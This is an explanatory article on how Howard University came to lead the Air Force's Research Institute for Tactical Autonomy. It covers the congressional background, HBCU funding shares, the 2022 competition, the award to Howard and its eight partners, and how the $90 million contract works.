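# The Founding of Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy

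## Military research centers at universities, and how Congress pressed for Black colleges to take part

The Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy (RITA) is a military research center at Howard University in Washington, D.C. Howard is one of the country's historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), schools founded before 1964 whose main purpose was to educate Black Americans. In January 2023 the US Air Force chose Howard to lead the center, working with eight other HBCUs, under a contract worth up to $90 million. The center studies tactical autonomy, in which machines act by themselves in short-term military tasks, with authority that humans delegate and limit.

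RITA is a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC), a nonprofit research organization attached to a university and sponsored by the Department of Defense for long-term work in a named specialty. The Air Force managed none of the 14 earlier UARCs. No HBCU led one either, although Congress had been telling the department since 1987 to bring HBCUs into defense research.

### How a UARC works

Joan Fuller, who directed the department's office for these centers, explained the model to interested colleges on August 9, 2022. Her slides are in the U.S. Air Force's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022), the briefing for that day's event. One component of the department, such as a military service or an agency, sponsors each center, and the department approves the center's specialties. Each center is an independent organization, separate from the university, and often has its own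 full-time researchers, some of whom may work inside the sponsor's offices. These researchers get broad access to sensitive and proprietary data, and in return the center must stay objective and free of conflicts of interest. The department decides every five years whether to continue the arrangement.

A center's most important legal privilege is that a defense office can send it work in its specialty without holding a competition. Federal agencies normally have to open their contracts to competition, but section 3204 of title 10 of the US Code lets an agency choose a particular source when that is necessary "to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research, or development capability" at an educational or other nonprofit institution. The center may also compete for other research unless its contract forbids it, according to *Defense Research Capacity at Historically Black Colleges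 and Universities* (2022), a National Academies study that Congress ordered.

Fuller said the designation brings no set-aside money. The offices that want work done pay for it out of their regular budgets, so a center without customers would have little more than the title. She said that basic research is not the focus and that, "ironically," neither is workforce development, although the Air Force presented a plan at the same event to use the new center to produce more scientists and engineers. Congress had also required funding and staffing ceilings for the major centers in 1994. The department had created only three new centers since 2004, despite what Fuller called numerous requests.

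The Navy managed five of the 14 existing centers, among them the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, whose specialties include hypersonics and robotics. The Army had four, including the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The Missile Defense Agency managed Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory, and US Strategic Command had a center at the University of Nebraska for detecting and countering weapons of mass destruction. Three offices under the Secretary of Defense managed the rest.

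### R1, R2 and the pull of existing capacity

The Carnegie Classification, a national system for sorting colleges by type, also groups doctoral universities by research activity. In 2022, it put those with "very high" activity in R1 and those with "high" activity in R2, using measures that included research spending, doctorates awarded and research staff size. The Department of Defense's *Air Force, DOD Plan New University Affiliated Research Center* (2022) noted that eleven HBCUs held R2 status that year and none held R1. Howard was one of the eleven.

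There is a circle here. Research spending helps a university reach R1, and the things that an R1 university already has help it win more research money. The National Academies committee described what these are: laboratories, a base of existing grants, staff who handle contracts and legal review, and professors with time to write proposals. In its focus groups with HBCUs and other minority institutions, most faculty were teaching three or four courses a semester. Ten institutions reported how many people they had to support research, and at three of them the answer was one. R2 HBCUs also had fewer graduate students than comparable universities, and with two exceptions fewer lead researchers. (The National Academies table behind that comparison lists Morehouse College as an R2 university and Morgan State as a baccalaureate college. The two look swapped.)

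UARCs further concentrate defense research money in a few universities. Of the 15 non-minority institutions that spent the most on defense research in fiscal 2019, seven had a UARC or a similar entity. Johns Hopkins spent $1.26 billion, including $1.19 billion at its Applied Physics Laboratory. The top 15 HBCUs and other minority institutions spent $59 million combined. Howard spent $2.6 million of that and ranked 200th in the country.

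Capacity may be only part of the explanation. The Century Foundation's *The CHIPS and Science Act Passed. What's That Mean for HBCUs?* partly blames the Carnegie ranking, arguing that federal agencies' reliance on it shuts HBCUs out of grants. The committee's data suggest that rank is also only a partial explanation, since the gaps in defense funding remained after the committee accounted for Carnegie class.

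### What Congress asked for, 1987 to 2021

Congress acted mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes programs but does not supply the money. In the 1987 act, Congress required the Defense Department to direct funding to HBCUs and other minority institutions, according to the National Academies committee.

The fiscal 2010 act created a standing program, now section 4144 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, that requires the Secretary of Defense to help Black colleges take part in defense research. The Secretary may provide grants, equipment, support for hiring faculty, and partnerships with defense laboratories, but the law doesn't require any particular form of help or set an amount or share of funding. Section 233 of the fiscal 2016 act gave every defense body that spends basic research money 180 days to write a strategy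 for supporting these colleges, including measures of how well they were doing at winning money outside the set-asides reserved for them.

Two sections of the fiscal 2020 act went further. Section 229 called for a more diverse research and engineering workforce, partly through contracts and other agreements with HBCUs and minority-serving institutions. Section 262 ordered the National Academies study. Congress listed 14 topics for the study, including how R1 universities had set up "a distinct legal entity" to win and administer defense work, which in hindsight seems to point toward a UARC. Congress also required the Secretary to deliver the final report by December 31, 2021, and by March 1, 2022 to begin carrying out each recommendation or explain in writing why not. The committee's report came out on April 28, 2022, after both deadlines.

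By then Congress had already legislated again. In the House, Anthony Brown of Maryland and Mike Turner of Ohio had won an amendment for a "Minority Institute for Defense Research" in the fiscal 2022 bill. The amendment mirrored their earlier bill, the BEACON Act. According to their statement on Vote Smart, *Brown, Turner Praise Inclusion of Amendment to Establish a Minority Institute*, that bill would have required a plan for a consortium of HBCUs and minority institutions to work as a UARC. It would also have made existing UARCs pass at least 5 percent of an awarded contract to minority institutions.

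The version that became law in December 2021, as section 220, was softer and dropped the 5 percent floor. It required the Secretary to develop a plan to promote defense research at minority institutions and raise their capacity, as the university association APLU (2021) summarized it. The Secretary also had to set "goals and incentives" to encourage UARCs, along with federal laboratories and research centers, to assess what minority institutions could do and, "if appropriate", to work with them. In that clause, UARCs are the established centers whose cooperation Congress wanted. Subject to appropriations, the Secretary "may establish a program" of competitive awards to build up the institutions' staff and facilities. Congress also more than doubled the department's budget request for its HBCU and minority-institution programs, to $73.2 million, though this was only an authorization.

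An Air Force spokeswoman, Laura McAndrews, later said this act had prompted the new center, according to *US Air Force and Defense Department Announce New University-Affiliated Research Center* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. She said the required plan was to "elevate a consortium" of HBCUs and minority-serving institutions. The act seems to have prompted the center without requiring it, since Congress had ordered only a plan and some incentives. The "minority institutions" of section 220 also included many colleges that are not HBCUs.

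### What the 2022 study found

The Defense Department asked the National Academies for the study in June 2020. *Strategic Commitment, Long-Term Investments Needed by Defense Department to Expand Research Capacity* (Frueh, 2022) reports that the committee's chair was Eugene DeLoatch, the founding dean of engineering at Morgan State, an HBCU. The committee soon found that the department's records were too patchy to use, so it turned to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, which assembled the data from public databases.

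Between fiscal 2010 and 2020, the department awarded about $67 billion in science and technology money to 1,183 colleges and universities. HBCUs and other minority institutions made up 13 percent of the recipients but received 1.3 percent of the money. The committee saw no significant growth for the great majority of them over those years, despite the NDAA provisions. Funding was also erratic. Norfolk State received $11.4 million in 2015 and $0.8 million in 2016, while Jackson State's funding fell from $6.0 million in 2010 to $0.6 million in 2020. Howard received about $25 million over the 11 years, so a $90 million ceiling is large by its standards even if the Air Force never orders that much.

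The committee put the average HBCU award at $469,000, against about $1.45 million at institutions outside the minority-serving groups. Yet the median HBCU grant was $348,000, slightly more than the $321,000 elsewhere, and both ran for three years. HBCUs won few awards (843 of nearly 49,000), their contracts tended to be smaller, and they largely missed out on the very large awards, which is where a UARC makes a difference. The National Academies text mistakenly gives the other institutions' total as $6.2 billion. The table has $62.5 billion, and only that figure yields the $1.45 million average.

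The committee thought HBCUs were getting less defense money than their existing capacity would justify, and its rough proxies tend to support that view. HBCUs and other minority institutions had about 5.5 percent of the lead researchers at universities equipped for such work, and HBCUs alone had 1.1 percent of the graduate students. Both figures exceed the matching shares of defense money, though the second also shows how small the HBCUs' research base was. In fiscal 2019 HBCUs and other minority institutions accounted for 1.1 percent of the university research spending that the Defense Department financed, compared with 1.9 percent for the Department of Energy and 2 percent for NASA.

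### Which share is right

The figure that reached the public was far smaller. When the Air Force announced its plan in June 2022, it said HBCUs received "less than .05 percent" of the department's research funding (reprinted in bdpatoday, 2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Start Tactical Autonomy Research Partnership With HBCUs* repeated that figure. McAndrews gave Diverse: Issues In Higher Education a figure ten times as high, less than 0.5 percent of the department's "research university funding".

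Some of the spread comes from counting different things. These are the shares in the National Academies data, with the applied-research row worked out from its dollar totals:

| What the share is a share of | HBCUs | Other minority institutions | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense science and technology awards to universities, fiscal 2010–2020 ($67.0 billion) | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.3% |
| The applied-research part of those awards ($12.4 billion) | 0.13% | 0.57% | 0.7% |
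| University research spending that the department financed, fiscal 2019 ($6.65 billion) | 0.37% | 0.72% | 1.1% |

The 2019 figure for HBCUs matches "less than 0.5 percent," but nothing in the table matches "less than .05 percent." At .05 percent, all HBCUs together would have accounted for at most about $3.3 million in 2019, when North Carolina A&T alone spent $4.9 million. The lower percentage would be correct only as a share of the department's entire budget for research, development, testing and evaluation. That budget was $95.9 billion that year, and the HBCUs' $24.7 million was about 0.03 percent of it. But science and technology made up only about 16 percent of that budget, so it is an odd basis for measuring universities' share. Given what McAndrews said, a misplaced decimal point is more likely.

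The 1.1 percent figure covers HBCUs and institutions where at least half the students belong to minority groups. The committee counted separately the many colleges that qualify as minority-serving under looser federal thresholds. Those colleges received $3.6 billion over the 11 years, and including them would raise the combined share from 1.3 to nearly 7 percent.

For the future center the applied-research row is the telling one, because the Air Force intended it to do mostly applied work. HBCUs had won $16 million of such money in 11 years. Howard is missing from the committee's list of the leading HBCU and minority recipients of it, a list that goes down to $350,000. (Some awards carried no clear label, so the true amounts may be higher.)

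The Air Force contrasted its funding figure with the 30 percent of African American professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) who graduate from HBCUs. In the Department of Defense account, Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the share as about 30 percent of African American STEM students. Professionals and students are different populations, so the number is best read as a rough indication of where Black scientists and engineers train.

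### What the committee recommended

The committee asked for at least a decade of support for laboratories, grant offices and relief from teaching. It wanted the Defense Department to at least double its fiscal 2020 funding for HBCU and minority-institution programs within two or three years, and then to match or exceed agencies such as Energy and NASA. Since basic research is only 0.4 percent of the defense budget, the committee said much of the money would have to come from other accounts. It also wanted the military services to run most of the programs. Bids that included HBCUs as real partners would get extra credit in competitions, and Congress would receive a yearly report based on proper data.

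The recommendations in the National Academies report mention UARCs as possible partners but do not include putting one at an HBCU. The committee's findings still supported the idea, because it observed that HBCUs and other minority institutions had never received the kind of large, long-term defense investment that could build research capacity, while the universities with UARCs had. According to the U.S. Air Force briefing, the Air Force secretary had already approved the plan for an HBCU-led center on March 22, 2022, five weeks before the committee published its report.

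## The Air Force plan and the competition, March to November 2022

### Where the idea came from

The plan for an HBCU-led center began with Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, and Tawanda Rooney, who was setting up its office for diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Rooney's office reported directly to the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall. While discussing how to make a difference to the service, the two realized that no HBCU ran a UARC. They recruited colleagues in the Air Force and the Pentagon and drew up a plan. Tim Williams, the project's manager, gave this account to interested colleges in the summer of 2022, in speaking notes that accompany the Air Force's *Industry Day University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2022).

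Kendall approved the plan on March 22 or 25, 2022. Williams's slides and notes give March 25, while a second Air Force slide deck for the same August 9 event gives March 22. The notes refer to August 9 as a future date, so they probably come from an earlier session, and March 22 may be a correction.

This account is somewhat hard to reconcile with McAndrews's statement that the fiscal 2022 defense act prompted the center, though both could be true. The act became law three months before Kendall's approval, and Coleman also cited it. But according to the presenter notes, the center "nests neatly" under the plans that Congress had ordered, which sounds more like officials finding support for an idea they already had.

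Coleman's office became the center's sponsor, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) handled the contracting. Williams's office, where Rooney was deputy director by June, managed the program. The team was already talking to colleges while it sought the approval it needed from Shyu, the under secretary for research.

### The announcement of June 27

Kendall, Shyu and Coleman presented the plan at the Pentagon on June 27, and each gave a different reason for it.

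Kendall acted because he was worried about China's military modernization and saw autonomy appearing in almost every conflict, including the war in Ukraine. According to the Department of Defense account, he told reporters that the existing UARCs left a gap in this field. The gap was probably narrower than he suggested. Fuller's list of specialties in the Air Force slides includes artificial intelligence and robotics at Johns Hopkins and human-machine systems at the University of Maryland, although no center's named specialty was autonomy.

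Shyu talked mostly about people, saying that national security depended on a larger supply of scientists and engineers and that people from different backgrounds think of solutions that others miss. She supported the second point with her own experience on a diverse engineering team. She also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the country should develop talent at universities whose students are US citizens, "rather than looking only externally for immigrants." Anyone doing classified work at the center would have to be a citizen.

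In the Air Force's *DAF seeking science research partnerships with HBCUs*, Coleman argued that HBCUs had been neglected. She called the gap between how many Black scientists and engineers they produce and how little defense funding they receive "clear evidence" of untapped potential. Her funding figure, "less than .05 percent," is doubtful, and even an accurate one wouldn't show that HBCUs could do this particular research. The Air Force later addressed this by requiring bidders to demonstrate research and engineering capabilities in autonomy.

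The officials promised $12 million a year for five years. Nextgov's *Air Force looks to HBCUs to lead its first university applied research* reported that Shyu's office and the Pentagon's acquisition office would each contribute $2 million a year, but it was unclear whether this was in addition to the $12 million. When a college asked in July, the Air Force said $12 million was the total, so its own share may have been $8 million a year.

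### From a grant to a contract

The first public outreach event took place on July 20, as Ripple reported in *UARC Outreach Event on Tactical Autonomy BAA* (2022). In several questions that day, colleges assumed the award would be a grant, which at $12 million a year would have totaled $60 million. The Air Force's written answers are inconsistent. It referred to "the grant" in one, wrote in another that the solicitation would name the funding mechanism, and wrote in a third that the award would be a contract, perhaps with grants later. The Air Force had said it would check and revise its answers after each event, so the third may be a later edit.

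On August 9 Coleman hosted an industry day, a briefing for possible bidders, in Alexandria, Virginia. By then the plan was a five-year contract under which the Air Force would place separately funded task orders as it needed work. The contract would be cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning the Air Force would reimburse the university's allowable costs and add a fee fixed in advance. The estimated value was still $60 million, but the briefing slides added a ceiling of about $90 million. The switch to a contract seems to have been recent, because DVIDS's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) on Tactical Autonomy Industry Day* (2022), a notice from the military's media service, still directed readers to the government's grants website for the solicitation, while the slides listed its contracting website.

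The form of the award affects who decides what the center does. A grant mainly supports a university's own project, while under this contract the Air Force buys research through task orders and can order less than the ceiling. Some colleges had worried that a grant would mean more management work and make it harder for other military services to add money. The Air Force replied that agencies transfer money the same way for grants and contracts. The $30 million between the estimate and the ceiling probably left room for those other customers, since a UARC depends on them.

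### What the Air Force meant by tactical autonomy

The Air Force defined tactical autonomy as "autonomous systems acting with delegated and bounded authority of humans" in short-term actions that serve a longer-term strategy. Under this definition, a drone might choose its own route to a search area but could not change its mission. The definition doesn't specify how tight the limits should be or whether the machine may decide to fire.

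The program's stated objectives described systems that would need "minimal supervision from humans" in the air, in space, in cyberspace, on the ground and at sea. But when a college asked about the balance between engineering and the study of human operators, the Air Force replied that its strategy did not assume machines would work without a human in the system, and that the level of human oversight was a research question for the center.

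The Air Force divided the field into three research areas, each with a problem that was holding back the use of autonomous systems.

**Trust in mission autonomy.** The Air Force Research Laboratory's solicitation, *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU led Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research* (2022), describes common machine-learning techniques as "inherently unpredictable." A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules that an engineer writes. Engineers can test it on many cases, but according to the solicitation they lack the mathematics to guarantee that it will act correctly in the others. Military users need predictable behavior and strong assurance because a mission and people's lives may depend on an untested case.

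The August slides describe trust from the operator's side. Operators who have spent time with a system form a mental picture of what it will do. They trust it if it behaves that way and they are willing to be "vulnerable" to its actions. This problem differs from the mathematical one because an operator can trust an unreliable machine or refuse to use a reliable one. The center would have to work on both problems. The notice also includes machine ethics, the attempt to make machines reason ethically, but only on the assumption that autonomous systems are capable of moral agency. The notice gives no argument for this large assumption.

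**Collaboration between platforms.** A platform here is a vehicle such as an aircraft, ship or satellite. Getting several platforms to work together is hardest in uncertain, changing conditions, where engineers increasingly rely on machine learning and so take on its unpredictability. According to the notice, many questions about designing such combined systems remain open. The slides give the goal as "mosaic warfare," which spreads military tasks over many crewed and uncrewed platforms instead of concentrating them in a few. Old and new equipment could then form, at a reasonable cost, an "adaptive kill web," a network of sensors and weapons that can regroup to find and strike targets. The phrase "kill web" makes the link to weapons much clearer than anything in the June press release.

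**Human-machine teaming.** Machines that are not autonomous enough to rely on need so much attention from their operators that much of their benefit is lost. Shared control also creates problems, because either the person or the machine may take the lead and it must be clear which one is leading. The Air Force wanted roles that could change, with a team member acting as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. It also wanted tests that define success and acceptable failure. Williams expected people to stay involved for the foreseeable future, whether the machines' unreliability was "real or perceived." He drew a comparison with elevator operators, who kept their jobs for over 100 years partly because people doubted the machinery.

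### The solicitation and who could bid

In June the Air Force planned to open the competition on August 15 and choose a winner by the end of the year. In the August slides, it moved the expected deadline for proposals to October and gave December 8 as the award date. AFRL issued solicitation FA9550-22-S-0001 on September 6, with proposals due on November 7. Bidders had until September 21 to send in questions, according to CSIAC (2022), a Defense Department information center.

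It was a broad agency announcement, meaning that the Air Force described research problems and invited universities to propose ways of solving them. The lead university had to be an HBCU with R2 status or higher, which left 11 candidates. Two were in Maryland (Morgan State and the University of Maryland Eastern Shore) and two in Texas (Texas Southern and Prairie View A&M). The others were Howard in Washington, Jackson State in Mississippi, Southern University in Louisiana, Clark Atlanta in Georgia, Tennessee State, North Carolina A&T and Florida A&M.

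Besides having R2 status, a bidder had to show in its proposal that it could do research and engineering in autonomy. The notice also called for a consortium with other HBCUs and with defense organizations, plans to produce more graduates in fields the military needs, and plans to support the Mentor-Protégé Program, which pairs small businesses with established defense contractors.

One university would win the contract and manage the rest of the consortium. HBCUs below R2 could join and receive money, and the Air Force encouraged them to offer their skills to several bidders at once. After the award, the consortium could recommend new members for the chief scientist's approval, and its plan could include a way to remove members that performed badly. Lead researchers at every member had to be US citizens or permanent residents in full-time, permanent jobs. They did not need security clearances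 at the start, which helped universities with little history of classified work. The Air Force promised to sponsor clearances later.

The Air Force told colleges in July that center funds could go only to HBCUs, which was the strictest rule. Other minority-serving institutions and R1 universities could take part only through an award or relationship that a member already had, and they couldn't receive any of the center's money. So the consortium couldn't use center funds to hire a leading laboratory at, say, Georgia Tech for autonomy skills it lacked.

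In the August slides, the two bases for selection are the proposal's merit and whether its costs are realistic and reasonable. On October 27, eleven days before the deadline, AFRL issued an amendment that updated the section on the main selection criteria "to provide the overall rating assessment," according to SamSearch's *Broad Agency Announcement for a HBCU Led Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research* (2022). That was late notice of the overall rating, especially for a university with a small grants office.

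### Why the Air Force could exclude everyone else

Federal law has seven exceptions to full and open competition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AFRL relied on two of them, both in section 3204.

The essential-research exception, which supports UARCs in general, fits this case fairly well because the Air Force wanted a lasting capability at a university, but it gives no reason to prefer HBCUs.

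AFRL presumably cited the other exception to supply that reason. Under the U.S. Code (2022), it applies when a law "expressly authorizes or requires" a purchase from a specified source. AFRL named section 4144, the standing program for defense research at minority institutions, as that law. The August slides paraphrase section 4144 as allowing the Secretary of Defense to limit funding to HBCUs.

Section 4144 allows the department to award contracts to HBCUs, but reading it as express permission to reserve a UARC for them is a stretch. According to the text in the U.S. Code's *Research and educational programs and activities*, the section covers every accredited minority institution and every college eligible for aid under two titles of the Higher Education Act. Its clause on limiting funds lets the Secretary favor institutions that have not received "a significant amount" of defense research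 money, whether or not they are HBCUs. The legal case for reserving the UARC therefore seems to rest mostly on the first exception. Neither law mentions Carnegie ranks, so the R2 rule was the Air Force's own choice.

When an agency uses either exception, a contracting officer normally has to justify it in writing and get approval before the award. The agency must publish the justification within 14 days after the award. The contract-tracking service Sweetspot summarizes the Air Force's justification in *J&A for Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2023). According to the summary, the Air Force cited the fiscal 2022 defense act, the "unique qualifications" of the HBCUs and the need for a more diverse pool of scientists and engineers. SamSearch's *J&A for Tactical Autonomy University Affiliated Research Center (UARC)* (2023) shows that the government posted the document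 on February 1, 2023. The competition was over by then, so a college excluded by the rules would have seen the full reasoning too late to influence them.

The contract record in HigherGov's *FA955023D0001* is inconsistent about the legal basis for limiting competition. One field lists "full and open competition after exclusion of sources," a category that belongs to section 3203. Another lists essential research as the reason for less than open competition, which matches section 3204. In practice, the Air Force held a competition that only 11 universities could enter as leaders.

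### Defense research and capacity building in one center

The Air Force wanted the consortium to do more than research. According to the August slides, the consortium had to raise at least one member from R2 to R1 and build a modern research facility for tactical autonomy. It also had to support education from kindergarten through postdoctoral training, with new courses for students and workers, better access to autonomy education for underrepresented schoolchildren, and teaching about the ethical, social and safety risks of autonomous systems.

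The list is odd for a UARC, given Fuller's remark about workforce development. Nextgov reported that Coleman acknowledged it was "unusual" to ask for research results and capacity building together. She said the Air Force understood "the historical inequities" and wanted to help the colleges while they delivered results. She ranked useful research first and stronger HBCUs second.

The Air Force had practical reasons too. It wanted more engineers to hire, and Rooney expected research money to build lasting relationships with the universities as well as help them move toward R1. The department already had other ways of building capacity. At the industry day, Evelyn Kent, who directed its HBCU and minority-institution program, described 60 equipment grants worth $28.5 million and a separate competition to help R2 institutions reach R1. Her program's research grants went up to $800,000 over four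 years. A UARC offered far more money in one place, with $12 million a year, enough to fund 15 of those grants at the maximum amount.

The two aims partly support each other, because research contracts pay for staff, equipment and doctoral students, which also help a university move toward R1. But most of the planned money was for applied research, where a military customer expects something usable. The quickest way to produce that is to give the work to the members with the strongest laboratories, while building capacity means giving some of it to other members. School programs also need funding, which can leave less for research.

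R1 status is a poor measure of the center's success because Carnegie classifies whole universities. A member could reach R1 mainly through medical research, and even excellent work on autonomy at the center might not move any member up.

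## The award, the announcement and the contract, January 2023

### Four offers

On January 19, 2023, the Defense Department included a notice about Howard in its daily list of new contracts. AFCEA's *Tactical Autonomy Research* reprints the notice in full. According to the notice, the Air Force had received four offers and would award Howard a $90 million research and development contract. The work would take place at Howard and on its partners' campuses and end by January 31, 2028. The Air Force committed $2,967,271 at the outset. The award came six weeks after the date planned in August.

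The notice names only the winner. Eleven universities could have led a bid, but only four did, and the other seven either stayed out or joined one of those bids. Center Maryland's *Morgan State University misses out on $90M Air Force contract* (2023), a summary of a Baltimore Business Journal story, identifies one of the three losing bidders. Morgan State had competed openly, advertising the partnership in August 2022 as "potentially worth billions" (Morgan State University, 2022). The contract is capped at $90 million, so that claim must have assumed decades of growth.

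The other two bidders are harder to identify. Before the bids were due, The EDU Ledger's *HBCU Enters History-Making Military Partnership* described Jackson State as "vying" for the center. It also quoted Charles Weatherford, Florida A&M's vice president of research, on how his university could combine its work on artificial intelligence and robotics to help the Air Force with hypersonic aircraft. But Weatherford was also talking to other R2 HBCUs about partnering, and Jackson State ended up on Howard's team, so their interest doesn't show that either university submitted its own bid.

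### Why Howard won

The Air Force does not appear to have published its ratings or a written explanation of its choice. According to Sweetspot's summary, the justification it posted on February 1 explains why only HBCUs with R2 status or higher could compete, not why Howard beat the other three.

The public reasons for choosing Howard come from interviews. Coleman told The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper, that the university's proposal was "clearly superior to all others" (*Howard Awarded $90 Million Research Contract with the Pentagon*, 2023). She said her team had looked at what each university already had in place, how it approached tactical autonomy and how it would manage a consortium. She particularly remembered that Howard was "willing to invest substantially" in hiring faculty. The EDU Ledger's *Howard Earns $90 Million DoD Contract, a First for an HBCU* reported that the Air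 Force said all four applicants were strong and Howard was the unanimous choice.

This praise came from the buyer in the week of the announcement, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the other proposals. The remark about hiring is the most informative part. Professors at many HBCUs have little time for research because they teach so much, so hiring new faculty would remove an obstacle. But judging proposals on hiring also favors universities with money to spend, even in a competition meant to help colleges that had missed out on that money.

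The Defense Department had already given Howard a $7.5 million grant in 2020 for a research center on AI and machine learning. Danda Rawat, an engineering professor and associate dean, led that center and the university's Data Science and Cybersecurity Center. Rawat now became the UARC's executive director and the contract's principal investigator. Howard had also been a partner of the University of Maryland's UARC for intelligence and security, so it had some experience with the UARC model.

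That base was small, though. In its announcement, Howard University counted 15 doctoral students and two master's students researching autonomous systems and machine learning. It called the contract its "first foray into government contracting," and one year of the expected funding would exceed the whole 2020 award. Howard also said the contract would make it "the national expert on tactical autonomy technology," which is hard to take seriously because Johns Hopkins was already doing robotics and AI work for the Navy.

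### The eight partners

Howard chose eight HBCUs to join it: Bowie State University in Maryland, Delaware State University, Florida Memorial University, Hampton University and Norfolk State University in Virginia, Jackson State University and Tougaloo College in Mississippi, and Tuskegee University in Alabama. McAndrews, the Air Force spokeswoman, had said before the competition that the winner would bring in three to 30 others.

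Wayne Frederick, Howard's president, told The Hilltop that the university wanted to partner with a mix of schools it knew well and schools it hoped to know better. "If we could partner with all of the HBCUs we would," he said. He didn't mention expertise in autonomy, though Howard's proposal may have. The partners' skills matter a good deal because the center's money could go only to HBCUs.

Jackson State was the only partner on the Air Force's list of 11 universities eligible to lead. It and Howard were therefore the only members with R2 status, and the Air Force wanted at least one member to move from R2 to R1. Defense money could also build research capacity at the other seven, but they would have to reach R2 before they could move to R1.

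### The ceremony of January 23

Four days after the notice, more than 100 people gathered on the second floor of Howard's Founders Library to hear Frederick, Kendall and Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense. They announced that the institute would be the first UARC associated with an HBCU and the first sponsored by the Air Force, according to the Department of Defense's *Howard University Will Be Lead Institution for New Research Center* (2023).

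Austin presented the center as a way to protect troops. WTOP's *Howard University to lead military research center funded by Defense Department* (2023) quotes him as saying its research would protect "our most precious asset," meaning "our men and women in uniform." He said that autonomous systems, "responsibly used," could spot threats to troops in real time, make maintenance safer and give commanders better information for "life and death decisions." In all of these examples a person still decides what to do. His examples did not include a machine helping to find and strike a target, although the Air Force's August slides had named an "adaptive kill web" as a goal. The written release was a little blunter than the speech. Austin told the audience that autonomy makes the military "faster, smarter and stronger," while U.S. Space Force's *U.S. Air Force Selects Howard University for Science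 Research Partnership* quotes him as saying "faster, smarter, and more combat-credible."

He also said that HBCUs produce 30 percent of Black STEM professionals but get "only a tiny fraction" of the department's research funding, which "just doesn't add up." The Hilltop, citing AFRL, put that fraction at less than 0.5 percent, rather than the doubtful .05 percent from June.

Kendall again talked about China, whose military modernization included "significant investments" in autonomy and artificial intelligence. In the release, he warned that if those who want peace don't solve the technical problems first, "those with malign intent will acquire a significant advantage." He also said the center would help "grow and diversify" the country's pool of scientists and engineers, particularly those working on national security, according to Howard University's *Howard’s Historic $90 Million Contract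 as a University Affiliated Research Center*.

Frederick said the center's main goal was research for the Air Force and the Defense Department, and that it was also meant to raise research capacity at Howard and its partners. He hoped it would help Howard reach R1 in the next Carnegie classification, which he expected in 2024. About a year earlier, he had started talking to his staff about bringing a national laboratory to an HBCU, but a UARC had been "nowhere close on our radar."

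In 2005, protesters against the militarization of the University of Hawaii occupied its president's office for a week over a planned Navy UARC. The EDU Ledger reported no protests at Howard. It quoted Ivory Toldson, a Howard professor who also worked for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. He called the award "a monumental achievement" but said both sides had to manage the contract openly and responsibly.

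### From ceiling to payment

The contract is a type called indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity. The two sides agree on general terms, a period for placing orders and a ceiling, but not on how much work the government will buy or when. The Air Force uses such a contract when it knows roughly what kind of research it wants over several years but cannot yet describe each project.

Projects begin as research topics, mostly from AFRL. In *Howard University selected to lead 15th University Affiliated Research Center*, a February 2023 article for the laboratory, Castrejon described the planned process. Howard would show the topics to the consortium, members would write proposals for the ones they wanted, and the laboratory's technical staff would help select the winners. So the partners had no assigned shares of the money and would have to propose work the Air Force wanted.

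The Air Force then places a task order, which sets out a particular piece of work with its own estimated cost and fee. Next it obligates money to the order, legally committing itself to pay up to that amount. It can obligate part of the order's value at the start and the rest later. Howard and its partners do the work, and Howard bills the Air Force for the costs that federal rules allow, such as salaries, equipment and a share of overhead.

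The fixed fee comes on top of these costs. Suppose an order has an estimated cost of $1 million and a fee of $50,000. If the research costs only $900,000, the Air Force pays $950,000. If the costs reach $1.1 million, the fee stays at $50,000, and the Air Force owes the extra $100,000 only if it has agreed to add the money. The arrangement suits research because it is hard to price work whose result is uncertain. But most of the money Howard receives reimburses it for what it has spent, and a university has to keep careful accounts to be reimbursed.

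The first task order appears to be the one for managing the center, which HigherGov lists with a start date of February 1, 2023, and an original value of $14,029,656 over five years. The $2,967,271 that the Air Force obligated in January is about 21 percent of that value, or roughly one year's share, and 3.3 percent of the $90 million ceiling.

At the time of the award, the Air Force had committed itself to about $3 million. Federal contracting rules require a contract of this type to guarantee a minimum order. The notice doesn't state one, but a first task order is often enough to satisfy the requirement. Once it had ordered the minimum, the Air Force could stop ordering without breaking the contract. The ordering period is also slightly unclear. HigherGov's record of the main contract shows an original end date of January 31, 2024, and a later extension to 2028. The extension may be a corrected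 entry, since the January notice already gave 2028 as the completion date, but it could also mean that the Air Force at first gave itself only one year to place orders.

As the contract's only holder, Howard was protected from competition for orders. By contrast, the same day's list, reprinted in *DoD Contracts* (Jones, 2023), included a $99 million Army engineering contract under which four firms would compete for every order. But no defense office had to send Howard any work. Seana McNeal, the center's deputy program manager at the laboratory, said the consortium would have to "prove themselves just like any other contractor."

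The next day's list included a $358 million option that the Navy exercised for the University of Texas's Applied Research Laboratory, one of the older UARCs, with work expected to run through September 2027. The option was worth about four times Howard's ceiling and covered a slightly shorter period. Offices throughout the Defense Department could fund the Texas contract. Howard's record lists a "single agency" as the user, though McNeal said other agencies could supply topics, presumably by sending their money through the Air Force.

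### Four figures for one contract

Reports of the award gave its value as $12 million a year, $18 million a year, $60 million or $90 million. All four figures come from two numbers in AFRL's September solicitation, an estimated ceiling of $90 million and "anticipated" funding of $12 million a year.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million a year | The Air Force's estimate | Funding the Air Force expected to provide |
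| $60 million | $12 million × 5 years | Expected funding over the whole contract |
| $90 million | The contract ceiling | The most the Air Force could order |
| $18 million a year | $90 million ÷ 5 years | The yearly average if orders reached the ceiling |

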